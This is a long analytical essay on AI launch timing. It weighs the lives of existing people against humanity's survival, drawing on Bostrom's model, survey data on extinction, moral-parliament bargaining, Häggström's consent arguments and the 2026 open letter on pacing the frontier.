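Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, turned Parfit's comparison of two wars into an experiment. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Most people ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst. The researchers then asked those people which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% dying and everyone dying. They counted those who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

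Other participants saw one of four changed versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, explaining that survivors could recover and go on to a long future. In the last, humanity would have a very long and much happier future unless everyone died. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. In total, 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States were divided among the five versions.

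| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survival leads to a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Parfit guessed correctly that most people would disagree with him. Oxford students gave similar answers: 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 77% in the utopian one. Among people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause, 86% found it uniquely bad in the basic version, although only 28 of them answered that question.

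The first LessWrong reader quoted this study as evidence that people do not care strongly about humanity's future. The result for the basic version supports him less than it seems to, because the test sets a high threshold. Suppose someone judges these catastrophes by the number of deaths plus an extra loss if humanity ends. For them, the first disaster is worse than no catastrophe by the deaths of 80% of the population, and extinction is worse than the first disaster by the deaths of the other 20% plus the extra loss. They will call extinction uniquely bad only if the second difference is larger, which means the extra loss must outweigh the deaths of 60% of the world, or 4.8 billion people. Someone who thought the end of humanity was as bad as four billion additional deaths would be counted as not finding it uniquely bad.

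The answers are also too coarse to show how much AI risk people should accept. If everyone has 40 years left, the deaths of 60% of the world remove an average of 24 years of life per person alive. Under the earlier section's formula for humanity's continuation, someone who values that continuation at 24 years of her own life should prefer launching now to never launching if the risk of catastrophe is below about 95%. For someone who values it at 4,000 years, the limit is 25%. Both could say that extinction is uniquely bad. Most participants gave the opposite answer. Taken literally, it means they value humanity's continuation at less than 24 years, which is close to simply counting life-years. But a disaster that killed 80% of people would also bring grief, hunger and disorder to the survivors. Participants who had those effects in mind could value humanity's continuation at more than 24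 years and still give that answer.

The version about sterility is the most relevant to the second reader's prediction. At least four in five participants in each country ranked universal sterility as the worst outcome, which fits his claim that people would find it terrible. But of those participants, more than half of the British and about seven in ten of the Americans saw a greater difference between no sterility and 80% sterility than between 80% and universal sterility. They may have been thinking mainly of the billions of people who would want children and be unable to have them. In the American sample, the result did not differ reliably from the result for the version in which people died. So people probably would be horrified by universal infertility, but much of their horror may be about the people living through it and not the end of humanity.

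Schubert and colleagues think the basic question leads people to focus on the victims and forget the future. The reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which supports this explanation. However, telling participants what to consider also hints at which answer the researchers find interesting, and half of the British participants still did not find extinction uniquely bad. People who did better on a test of resisting wrong but tempting answers were somewhat more likely to find it uniquely bad. That could mean that reflection leads people to this view, but the study did not test this by making anyone reflect for longer.

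The utopian version had the largest effect, so people seem to care about how good the future would be as well as whether there is one. Someone who promises health and abundance after a successful launch of superintelligence gives listeners a reason to want it sooner, but also a reason to think that a failed launch would destroy more.

An earlier survey in the same work suggests that people do not reach these views by adding up happy lives. Of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad. On a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, they averaged 6.0 on how strongly they felt that humanity must prevent extinction, but only 4.5 on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports that people preferred a longer history with fewer people alive at a time,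 such as a million people for 300,000 years, to a shorter one with more. If two histories contain equally many happy lives, the total gives no reason to prefer the longer one, so this preference looks more like the attachment to humanity itself that Frick defends.

### How high a priority people give it

Many people who call extinction terrible still put other problems first. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five online studies, four in the United States and one in China, run between 2022 and 2024. In the three that included the question, between 66% and 70% of participants said it would be bad if humanity went extinct in the next hundred years, between 21% and 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly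 for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. A count of life-years leaves out these reasons, though it does include the deaths themselves.

When researchers asked Americans about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The typical participant thought the world spent 2% of its income on this and should spend 11%. But when another group of 251 Americans ranked eight problems, preventing extinction came sixth on average. They put healthcare first, followed by poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ranked only transport and car crashes below extinction.

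Participants thought extinction was likely enough to worry about. The median estimate of its chance within about a century was 5% in the first American study and 15% in the Chinese one. The same American participants said the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority, and the Chinese participants said 40%.

Two experiments tried to change these judgements. In one, with 1,000 Americans, half of the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered the median chance of human extinction at which they would make preventing it the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. But it hardly changed how they then divided limited resources between preventing extinction and addressing problems such as healthcare and education. In the other experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability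 of an outcome by its size. This did not raise the priority they gave to preventing extinction. Coleman and colleagues suggest that such priorities may be fairly fixed, although they also consider that participants may not have known how to apply the lesson.

The 30% figure does not show how much AI risk people would accept, because the ranking concerns how to spend money. Someone can want the next billion dollars to go to hospitals and still refuse to let a company take a 5% chance of killing everyone. She might reasonably think that more money would do little to reduce the risk of extinction. Banning a dangerous launch need not take money from hospitals, though it might delay new treatments. The high ranking of healthcare does support one part of Bostrom's approach, since it suggests that people care a great deal about the health of those now alive. The oldest of these answers also date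 from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when far fewer people had thought about advanced AI.

### Longer lives and slower AI

Polls about AI itself show more caution. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, nearly two-thirds said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only about one in twenty supported fast development without regulation. The wording probably affected the answers, because few people will object to waiting for proof of safety when the question does not mention who might die in the meantime. People might answer differently if the wait were described as a delay in curing cancer.

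People are also less eager for very long lives than the timing model assumes. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked about 2,000 American adults whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Fifty-six percent said they would not, although about two-thirds expected that most other people would. Many may have imagined extra decades of frailty, a confusion that Bostrom warns about. Still, if many people do not particularly want to reach 120, we can't assume that they value 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40.

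Neither poll asked people to weigh a longer life against a chance that everyone dies. Haggstrom guesses that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would not name 95%, 20% or even 1%. He expects her to react with disbelief. Even if he is right, her disbelief would not show what she would choose if she took the offer seriously. He anticipates the reply that people are confused about what they really want and that Bostrom's figures describe it better, and he calls this paternalism. The experiments give that reply some support, because a few added sentences can change what people say. But reminding people of the long-term future made them care more about humanity's continuation, so correcting this particular confusion would not bring them closer to simply counting life-years.

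A survey could measure the trade-off in steps. It could first describe a treatment that would either give a person a healthy life of 1,400 years or kill only that person, and ask people the highest risk of death they would accept. It could then ask the same question about a treatment whose failure would kill everyone. Suppose a woman with 40 years left would accept a 30% risk to herself but only a 10% risk to everyone. Her first answer implies that she values the long life as much as about 57 ordinary years. Her second implies that she values the survival of everyone else, including later generations, as much as about 114 years of her own life. A third question, in which failure would kill nearly everyone but leave enough people to rebuild, would help separate her concern for people now alive from her wish that humanity continue.

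## How far the verdict on speed changes with what is counted

Two people who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree by decades about when to launch it. We can see how large the disagreement gets by keeping the facts fixed and changing only what each person wants to protect.

Suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With Bostrom's constant death rate, the average life expectancy of existing people is then highest if the launch comes in about eight months, when the risk is still almost 19%. Some published estimates are close to 20%, though they do not all measure the chance that everyone dies. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio put the probability that AI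 "turns out catastrophic" at 20% in 2023. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models rivalry between countries, uses 15%.

### The best date for the species

Someone who mainly wants humanity to continue does not have to count ordinary deaths during the wait, because births make up for them. Her worry is that humanity might end in some other way before the launch. Let b be the background extinction risk. As before, p0 is the present catastrophe risk and r is the speed of safety progress, here about 0.105. If the launch comes after t years, and a successful launch ends the other dangers, humanity survives with probability

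S(t) = e^(−b·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)).

The first part is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. The results below come from a separate calculation, not Bostrom's.

Call the remaining catastrophe risk p. One more year of waiting lowers the first part by a proportion b. Research during that year removes about r·p of risk, which raises the chance of success, 1 − p, by a proportion r·p/(1 − p). Humanity's prospects are best when the gain has fallen to the level of the loss:

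r·p/(1 − p) = b, which gives p = b/(b + r).

If the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year, the target is a catastrophe risk of 0.9%, and research takes about 29 years to reach it. If the background risk is 1% a year, the target is 8.7% and the wait is about 8 years.

The 29-year wait raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 96%, but about a third of the people now alive would die before the launch if death rates rise with age, as they do in the corrected version of Bostrom's model.

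Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder that leads to the same rule. Binder weighs state risk, which builds up while humanity remains in a vulnerable condition, against transition risk, the one-off danger of leaving that condition. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. "Safety" here has to mean the chance that the launch succeeds. Research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year raises that chance by about 2.6% a year when the risk is 20%, but by only 0.1% a year once the risk is below 1%.

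Under the same rule, a frightened government might launch too early for everyone else. If it saw a 1% chance each year that a rival would destroy it, and cared only about its own survival, it would launch at a risk of 8.7%. If humanity faced a background extinction risk of only 0.1%, 8.7% would be about nine times the risk at which a launch is best for the species.

### Which dangers count as background risk

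Whether a wait of 8 or 29 years is better depends on whether other disasters would end humanity or only devastate it. A reader of Bostrom's paper put the chance of nuclear annihilation and similar disasters at perhaps 1% a year, but thought they would set humanity back by a hundred or a thousand years without ending it. If so, the background extinction risk is well below 1% a year, and the longer wait is better for the species.

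Another reader argued that building superintelligence to escape other dangers makes sense only if the launch is less risky than several decades of those dangers. Over 30 years, a background risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 3%, which is lower than the 20% risk of launching now. A background risk of 1% a year adds up to 26%, which is higher. But this comparison leaves out research that could make the launch safer in the meantime. With that research included, even at a background risk of 1% a year, humanity has an 84% chance of survival if the launch comes in eight years, against 80% if it comes now.

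The calculation also assumes that the background risk stays constant, but it might rise if biotechnology kept advancing during a pause in AI. If the background risk started at 0.1% and doubled every ten years, the best wait for the species would be about 18 years instead of 29.

### The dates side by side

The table uses the same 20% risk and 10% safety progress throughout. The figures for individuals and for existing people come from the earlier calculations.

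| What counts | Yearly chance of losing it while waiting | Best wait | Catastrophe risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 80-year-old's own life | 5%, rising | None | 20% |
| A 30-year-old's own life | 0.1%, rising | 17 years | 3% |
| Existing people, Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 8 months | 19% |
| Existing people, actual death rate | 0.76%, rising | 8 years | 8% |
| The species, higher background risk | 1% | 8 years | 9% |
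| The species, lower background risk | 0.1% | 29 years | 1% |

Much of the apparent conflict between the interests of existing people and those of the species comes from the death rate Bostrom uses. The actual rate from ordinary causes is now about 0.76% a year, and at that rate existing people should want to wait about eight years. Someone who cares about the species and fears a 1% background risk should want to wait just as long, because the two percentages are close. A healthy 30-year-old who cares only about herself should want to wait more than twice as long.

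The speed of research affects the size of the disagreement as well as the dates. The next table keeps the starting risk at 20%.

| Risk removed by research each year | Existing people, Bostrom's death rate | The species, 1% background risk | The species, 0.1% background risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | 79 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 8 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.8 years | 7 years |
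| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |

When research is slow, the choice of what to count can move the launch date by most of a century. If research removes 1% of the risk a year, the first year of waiting lowers a 20% risk by 0.2 percentage points. That reduction outweighs a 0.1% background extinction risk, but not the ordinary deaths of that year, even at the actual death rate. When research is very fast, everyone can have a fairly safe launch within three years, so the choice of what to count matters little. People who disagree about what to protect therefore share an interest in speeding up safety research.

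### A small sacrifice for later generations

Most people care both about their own lives and about what comes after them. A LessWrong reader rebuilt Bostrom's basic model to find how long people could wait if they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, the launch moves from eight months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. Across the scenarios in Bostrom's table, every launch came at least four years later, and many came 10 to 20 years later.

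The reader then supposed that people would give up half their life expectancy. The wait became at least 28 years in every scenario. People would still expect to live more than 550 years if the starting risk was 20% or less, and more than 140 years if it was 80%.

The error mentioned earlier, which the reader found while checking the code, is in the wait that Bostrom's table gives for a 95% risk and 1% safety progress. The printed figure is correct for a risk of 80%, so it may have come from the neighbouring column. The mistake makes the basic model appear to produce short waits more consistently than it does, but it does not affect the 20% case.

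The reader's method finds the latest launch a person could accept for a given sacrifice, but it does not check whether the sacrifice does any good. The reader concedes that the sacrifice achieves nothing without safety progress, and that it may be unreasonable when research removes 99% of the risk each year. The method can also allow too long a wait in ordinary cases. With a 20% risk and 10% progress, giving up half of one's life expectancy allows a wait of about 38 years. That is nine years longer than is best for the species at a background risk of 0.1%, so the extra years would shorten people's lives and slightly reduce humanity's chance of survival.

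At Bostrom's death rate, the 29-year wait reduces existing people's life expectancy by about 38%, and the 8-year wait by about 6%. Nobody who cares only about existing people's life expectancy and humanity's chances has a reason to give up half of that life expectancy. Most of the benefit also comes from the early years of waiting. At a background risk of 0.1%, a delay that reduces life expectancy by a tenth improves humanity's chances about three-quarters as much as the full 29 years would. Someone who cares only moderately about later generations should therefore still support a delay of about a decade.

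### Counting the Earth or human values

For people who want to protect nature or human values, the death of everyone may not be the right measure of failure. The table shows how the best wait changes with the measure used, again assuming a 20% catastrophe risk and 10% safety progress. The rows on human values also assume a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and that any launch ends this background risk.

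| Aim and assumption | What counts as failure | What waiting costs | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect nature, if a hostile AI would certainly destroy it | The end of people and nature | 0.125–0.5% of species a year | 27–14 years |
| Protect nature, if a hostile AI would probably spare it (10% chance of destruction) | The end of nature | 0.125–0.5% of species a year | 5 years or none |
| Protect human values, if AI successors would be worth nothing | The end of humanity | 0.1% chance a year that civilization ends | 29 years |
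| Protect human values, with a further 15% risk of permanent powerlessness | The end of humanity, or its loss of all influence | The same | 34 years |
| Protect human values, if AI successors would be worth half as much as people | Half of the future's value | The same | 22 years |
| Protect human values, if AI successors would be worth 95% as much | A twentieth of the future's value | The same | 7 months |

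The last row gives almost the same date as Bostrom's basic model, but for a different reason. The case for speed in Bostrom's model is that people are dying of old age, while for someone who thinks AI successors would be nearly as good as people, it is that even a launch that killed everyone would leave those successors to carry on. People with these two views could vote for the same policy while disagreeing about whether a failed launch would be a disaster.

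The row on powerlessness assumes that research reduces that danger as quickly as it reduces the risk of death.

Some people also expect AI to spread life beyond the Earth. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes this argument to four speakers. Two argue that a single disaster would be less likely to end all life if life existed in several places. This is a good reason to want advanced technology eventually, but not to hurry. Complex animals have survived on Earth for more than 500 million years, so natural disasters that could end all life must be very rare. If such a disaster had a one in 100 million chance each year, and nothing else mattered, the formula for the species would give a wait of about 138 years. When the background risk is small, each tenfold drop in it adds about 22 years to the wait.

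### Where the verdicts agree

The disagreement disappears if the launch is already very safe. If the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year, launching now is best for the species when the launch risk is below about 0.9%, and even more clearly best for the average existing person. People who think humanity faces fewer other dangers will want a lower launch risk. In *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing AI?*, an online exchange about ending a pause, one participant considered a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each new GPT model and worried that the risks would add up if solving problems such as climate change took several models. If safety research reduces the launch risk by 10% a year, waiting for a risk of 1 in 10,000 is best for the species only if the background extinction risk is about 1 in 95,000 a year. Reducing the launch risk that far from 20% would take 72 years.

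All of these calculations also count against delay if it brings no safety progress, because people and species keep dying and the launch never gets safer. The parties can still disagree about whether to launch immediately or never. The formula for the species favours an immediate launch even at a risk of 99%, because a constant background risk would eventually end humanity and the formula gives no value to the time before that. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity could expect about another thousand years, and few people who love humanity would give up those years for a 1% chance of lasting safety. The formula works for comparing launch dates, but it cannot show that a very dangerous launch is better than none.

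Higher background danger shortens the best wait, whether we count the species or only existing people. For the species, the best wait falls to zero once the background extinction risk passes about 2.6% a year. At that rate humanity would have only a 7% chance of lasting another century, much lower than most people believe. Smaller dangers can still shorten the best pause for existing people. In Bostrom's example where AGI is ready now and the catastrophe risk is 20%, the best pause is normally 1.3 years. It would fall to less than seven months if the arrival of AGI doubled everyone's chance of dying, perhaps by making weapons easier to build. Conversely, Bostrom accepts that if people could become individually and collectively safe, counting existing people would favour much slower and more cautious development.

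Economists have made a related argument for speed on behalf of later generations. Bostrom describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could end it but too poor to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth raises the danger in the short run, but it can end the dangerous period sooner and improve humanity's chance of long-term survival. The argument is weaker for superintelligence than for growth in general, because much of the danger comes from the launch itself and research can reduce it beforehand.

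A short pause just before deployment has the widest support. In Bostrom's examples, the early burst of safety progress would cut a 20% risk to about 10.5% in 16 months. Around 80 million people would die of ordinary causes in that time, but the safer launch would save about 760 million lives in expectation. In the example where progress then slows to 5% a year, 16 months is the best pause both for existing people and for the species at a background risk of 1%. An 80-year-old thinking only of himself would want to end the pause after about four months, while someone who cares about the species and puts the background risk at 0.1% would continue it for 33 years. All of them would support pausing for the first few months, provided the burst of progress happens.

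The case for hurrying to build AGI first depends more on what is counted. In the earlier example, where AGI is five years away and research removes only 5% of the risk a year until then, building it at once was best for existing people. For the species, it is best only if the background extinction risk is above about 0.6% a year. Below that level, it is better to take the time for research, even at this slow rate.

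### How a pause could backfire

All of these dates assume that a pause goes as planned. Bostrom lists fourteen possible harms of a pause, including the dangers mentioned earlier: a pause that comes too early, a shift of work to military projects or less cooperative countries, lasting controls, and a sudden leap in AI afterwards. The leap could be harder to cope with because people would not have lived with the intermediate systems first.

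A campaign might also hinder the people trying to make AI safe. Badly written rules could burden them with paperwork, and AI companies could unite against critics and cut safety researchers' funding. If governments ignored calls for a pause and no disaster followed, fewer people would listen to the next warning. Bostrom also mentions recession, political violence and conflict between countries that accuse each other of cheating. He grants that a failed campaign could do some good, for example by persuading governments to pay for safety research as an easier alternative.

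A reader answered the list point by point and thought most of it attacked a weak version of the proposal. The reader thought a pause in 2023 might have come too early, but one in 2026 probably would not. The reader also objected that many of the other items describe a pause that fails, which does not show that racing ahead is safer. This criticism is fair because even a leaky pause might be better than no pause, so each item needs comparing with what would probably happen otherwise.

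The reader's other replies are mixed. The reader answered the worry about recession by saying that the world was prosperous before it had anything like AGI. That is true, but a sudden collapse in investment can cause a recession even if people could live well without the product. On the worry about a police state, the reader said that governments already control nuclear material without one, and that large data centres are no harder to control at present. On the worry about a leap in progress after a pause, the reader said that a real pause would also stop work on chips and algorithms. These last two answers are hard to combine. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but to stop people from inventing better algorithms they would have to watch what researchers do on ordinary computers, which is much closer to the kind of control Bostrom fears.

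Cheating is a more basic problem, because a country might not pause if it expected its rival to continue. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a catastrophe would destroy both sides, making it worse does nothing to slow the race, because the danger enters both sides' calculations and cancels out when they decide how soon to deploy.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives more reason for hope. In its model, each country chooses between safety and racing, and can regard catastrophe as worse than losing to its rival. A country that does, and is far enough ahead, will pause out of self-interest because it will probably win anyway. If each side fears its rival's victory more than catastrophe, both may race even though they expect it to end in ruin. What a government cares about therefore affects whether a pause is possible at all in this model. A government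 that cares about later generations as well as its living citizens has more to lose from extinction, so it has more reason to risk falling behind. Its restraint will help only if its rival does not launch instead.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concludes that halting the race would require all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate. Bostrom agrees that tight worldwide enforcement would leave fewer places for dangerous work to continue. But he thinks it would also make a permanent ban more likely, because development could not continue in any country. He expects this danger to be greater if a pause comes from a mass movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful than if officials adopt one for practical reasons.

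The acceptable chance of a permanent ban depends heavily on what is counted. In Bostrom's basic model, waiting eight months adds only about ten months to an average life expectancy of 1,120 years, so a 0.08% chance that the wait would never end cancels the gain. With the actual death rate, waiting eight years adds about 80 years of life expectancy and is worthwhile if the chance of a permanent ban is below about 7%. For the species, at a background extinction risk of 0.1%, the 29-year wait is worthwhile if that chance is below about 17%. This limit is probably too strict, because it treats a permanent ban as no better than immediate extinction, although humanity might live under one for a thousand years.

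## How to decide when the concerns conflict

Most people care about more than one of these concerns, and many are unsure how much each should count. Someone might be fairly confident that existing people come first, but also suspect that humanity's continuation matters in itself. The two views can favour launch dates decades apart, but she can support only one policy.

### The moral parliament

Someone unsure which moral view is right could follow the one she finds most convincing, but she would then give no weight to another view she thinks may well be right. Or she could score every outcome under each view, multiply the scores by her confidence in that view, and add them up. This requires a common scale, and a view that counts enormous numbers of lives will usually determine the result. If she gave only a 1% chance to the view that preventing a birth is as bad as a death, the 130 million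 billion births of a billion-year future would still outweigh the eight billion people now alive by more than 160,000 to one.

Bostrom (2009), describing work he was doing with Ord, proposed that a person unsure which moral view is right imagine a parliament. Each view gets seats in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right, the delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Bostrom called the model a kind of metaphor and did not think it exactly correct. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) developed it further. A view's seats depend on its credibility, so it cannot dominate the parliament just because, according to that view, more lives are at stake.

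The voting rule matters because, under simple majority voting, delegates for a view with 51% of the seats could ignore all the others. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. If 60% of delegates vote for one date and 40% for another, a lottery gives the first date a 60% chance and the second a 40% chance. Delegates who dislike the gamble have a reason to agree on a date in between.

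Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, consider the parliamentary idea extremely underspecified and use bargaining theory to make it more precise. If there are only two options and the parliament never compares stakes across views, bargaining cannot take into account that the choice is trivial on one view and a matter of life and death on another. When there are several issues to settle, delegates can give way on the ones they care about less.

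When readers criticised his timing paper, Bostrom brought up the parliament again, saying that the person-affecting view might be one caucus in it and that it is useful to work out what each caucus wants before combining them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the paper treats this view as a reasonable main guide to what society should do. He wanted conditional claims, such as "if you count only existing people, then this follows", but found unconditional ones, such as the comparison with heart surgery. He also thought that the starting assumption almost settled the conclusion and that few readers would notice.

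Bostrom asked whether he could have been more upfront about his person-affecting assumption than putting it in the title, which ends "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". Habryka answered that existing people care about the future of humanity, so the title does not tell readers that the paper leaves that concern out. The second sentence of Bostrom's abstract does name the assumption, so he did not hide it. But the surgery comparison is in the first sentence, with no condition attached, so people can easily quote it alone. Kulveit predicted that they would, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

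Bostrom's 2026 paper presents the case for only one caucus, and a parliament also needs to hear from the others. Bostrom writes that he may never get round to the matching analysis of how to minimise existential risk. Häggström calls the paper's stated limits a "deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half first. That seems a little harsh, since Bostrom had already spent two decades publishing work on existential risk, but anyone who reads only this paper will miss that work.

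### A pause that both sides could support

In an example from Bostrom, AGI is ready now, the catastrophe risk is 20%, and the early burst of safety progress slows to 5% a year after 16 months and later to 2%. One caucus wants the highest average life expectancy for existing people. The other wants the best chance that humanity survives, and believes other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of ending it. The table shows scores for four pauses, using the actual, rising death rate.

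| Length of pause | Catastrophe risk at launch | Average remaining life of existing people | Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1,120 years | 80.0% |
| 16 months | 10.5% | 1,242 years | 89.4% |
| 5 years | 8.6% | 1,232 years | 90.9% |
| 33 years | 4.7% | 844 years | 92.2% |

Both caucuses prefer a 16-month pause to an immediate launch. That length is best for existing people, but the species caucus would prefer 33 years.

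Suppose existing people have 60% of the seats and the species has 40%. If each caucus votes for its favourite, the lottery gives existing people an average of about 1,083 years and humanity a 90.5% chance of survival. A guaranteed five-year pause is better on both counts, so both caucuses should accept it. It lowers existing people's life expectancy by less than 1% compared with a 16-month pause. At Bostrom's higher death rate it lowers it by about 7%, but they still do better than in the lottery.

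The caucuses can also trade. More than 300 million people would die of ordinary causes during a five-year pause, so delegates for existing people could demand more medical research or better brain preservation in return for accepting one. The species caucus has little to lose by supporting either. Delegates for human values could ask for some of the time to be used to write laws that keep people in charge of firms and governments.

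The agreement depends on the burst of safety progress. If research removed a steady 5% of the risk each year from the start, delegates who accepted Bostrom's death rate would want to launch immediately.

### Who may take the risk

A moral parliament can help one person decide what to support, but it gives her no authority over anyone else, because she assigns the seats according to her own confidence in each view and the people who might die have no seats.

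In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), a taxi driver reaches a bridge that is starting to open and asks his passengers whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would say no, but he points out that the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had asked few if any of the world's eight billion people before preparing to release a new model.

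Informed consent to surgery means that the patient understands the risks and can refuse. Häggström considers whether the same standard could apply to a technology that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, one refusal would stop it, and most large engineering projects would be impossible. Without a veto, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues, the term "informed consent" is inappropriate, because individuals cannot opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical concept does not suit decisions of this size and asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would require voters who understood AI risk and elections fought mainly over it. He wrote in 2025 that neither existed.

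Häggström is more specific in his 2026 essay, where he asks for consent from at least a "solid majority of the world's population". He accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, which even he finds a bit much. He says his earlier paper insisted on informed consent, but this is slightly inaccurate, because the paper rejected that standard in favour of a democratic one. He also complains that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, and sees a "shockingly elitist mindset" in the omission.

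Häggström directs his charge of paternalism at a defence that Bostrom has not made. He objects to accepting a 95% chance that everyone dies in order to give people very long lives, not to all paternalism.

Bostrom again answers that analysing the trade-offs does not settle who should choose. He told Kulveit that the actual decision will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the useful question is how people can nudge them.

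Voters would need an analysis like his to give informed consent. But if he expects the process to lack legitimacy, the people most likely to use his results are those who already control AI development. Häggström says the thought of the paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares.

A vote on whether to risk extinction for the chance of much longer lives might not go the way Häggström expects. He had said that someone should at least ask people for permission first. One reader of his essay, who would accept a 1% risk of extinction for that chance and would think seriously about 20%, agreed that asking would be nice but warned him not to take the result of a referendum for granted. The reader added that most decisions in history were made without a vote.

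Even purely selfish voters might not choose the date that is best on average. With a 20% risk now and steady safety progress of 10% a year, that date is about eight years away. If every adult in the world voted for the date best for them, the middle voter would be about 40 years old. At the approximate death rates used earlier for healthy people, that voter would want to wait about 13 years. A launch would also endanger children, who could not vote, and counting them would make the middle date later.

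Consent would also have to cover more than one release. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk from AI that a person would accept in return for its benefits, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model, because the risks accumulate. After 35 releases with a 2% risk each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

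### Whether the dying have consented to delay

A 75-year-old with cancer could tell Häggström that nobody has asked her whether she agrees to wait, either. If others need her agreement before exposing her to a deadly risk, it may seem unfair that they can block a treatment that might save her.

A patient may accept an operation with a 20% chance of killing her, because it is her life. But she has no right to a treatment with a 20% chance of killing everyone in her city, even if she will certainly die without it. Her neighbours do her no wrong by refusing, although she may die as a result. She therefore cannot demand the launch of advanced AI over other people's objections, but her interests still count. She can fairly ask for a vote on how long the delay lasts, and for a serious effort to find other treatments in the meantime.

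Häggström's rule also makes waiting the default. If a solid majority means 60%, then just over 40% of people could keep everyone waiting. The opposite rule, under which only a solid majority could delay a launch, would let just over 40% endanger everyone. Waiting is easier to defend as the default because people can reverse a decision to wait a year later, but can't reverse a launch that kills everyone. But about 62 million people would die in that year, so a fair procedure would repeat the vote at regular intervals and offer a choice of dates. A single yes-or-no vote could turn a temporary delay into a permanent one that few people wanted.

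### What people said about pace in 2026

Governments and companies have not held such a vote, but the argument over pace became very public in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signatories do not ask for a slowdown now. They hope for a "dramatically better future" and fear that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it.

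A moral parliament aims for agreement in which people support one measure for different reasons. The open letter from frontier lab employees on pacing AI development drew this kind of support. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, notes that the letter does not spell out the threats to human existence, which he thinks helped people with different views to sign. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

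The signatories gave their reasons in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the *Pacing the Frontier* website, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." He did not say whether he meant the survival of people now alive or of the species. Christian Ryan of Anthropic was concerned about the liberties of the free world and everyone's prosperity. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that it may be in "humanity's best interest for the future to not arrive all at once" (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI progress*).

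Company leaders spoke more about society's ability to cope. Altman said slower development might give society time to "harden" around new capabilities, and Anthropic wanted time "so society can prepare" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

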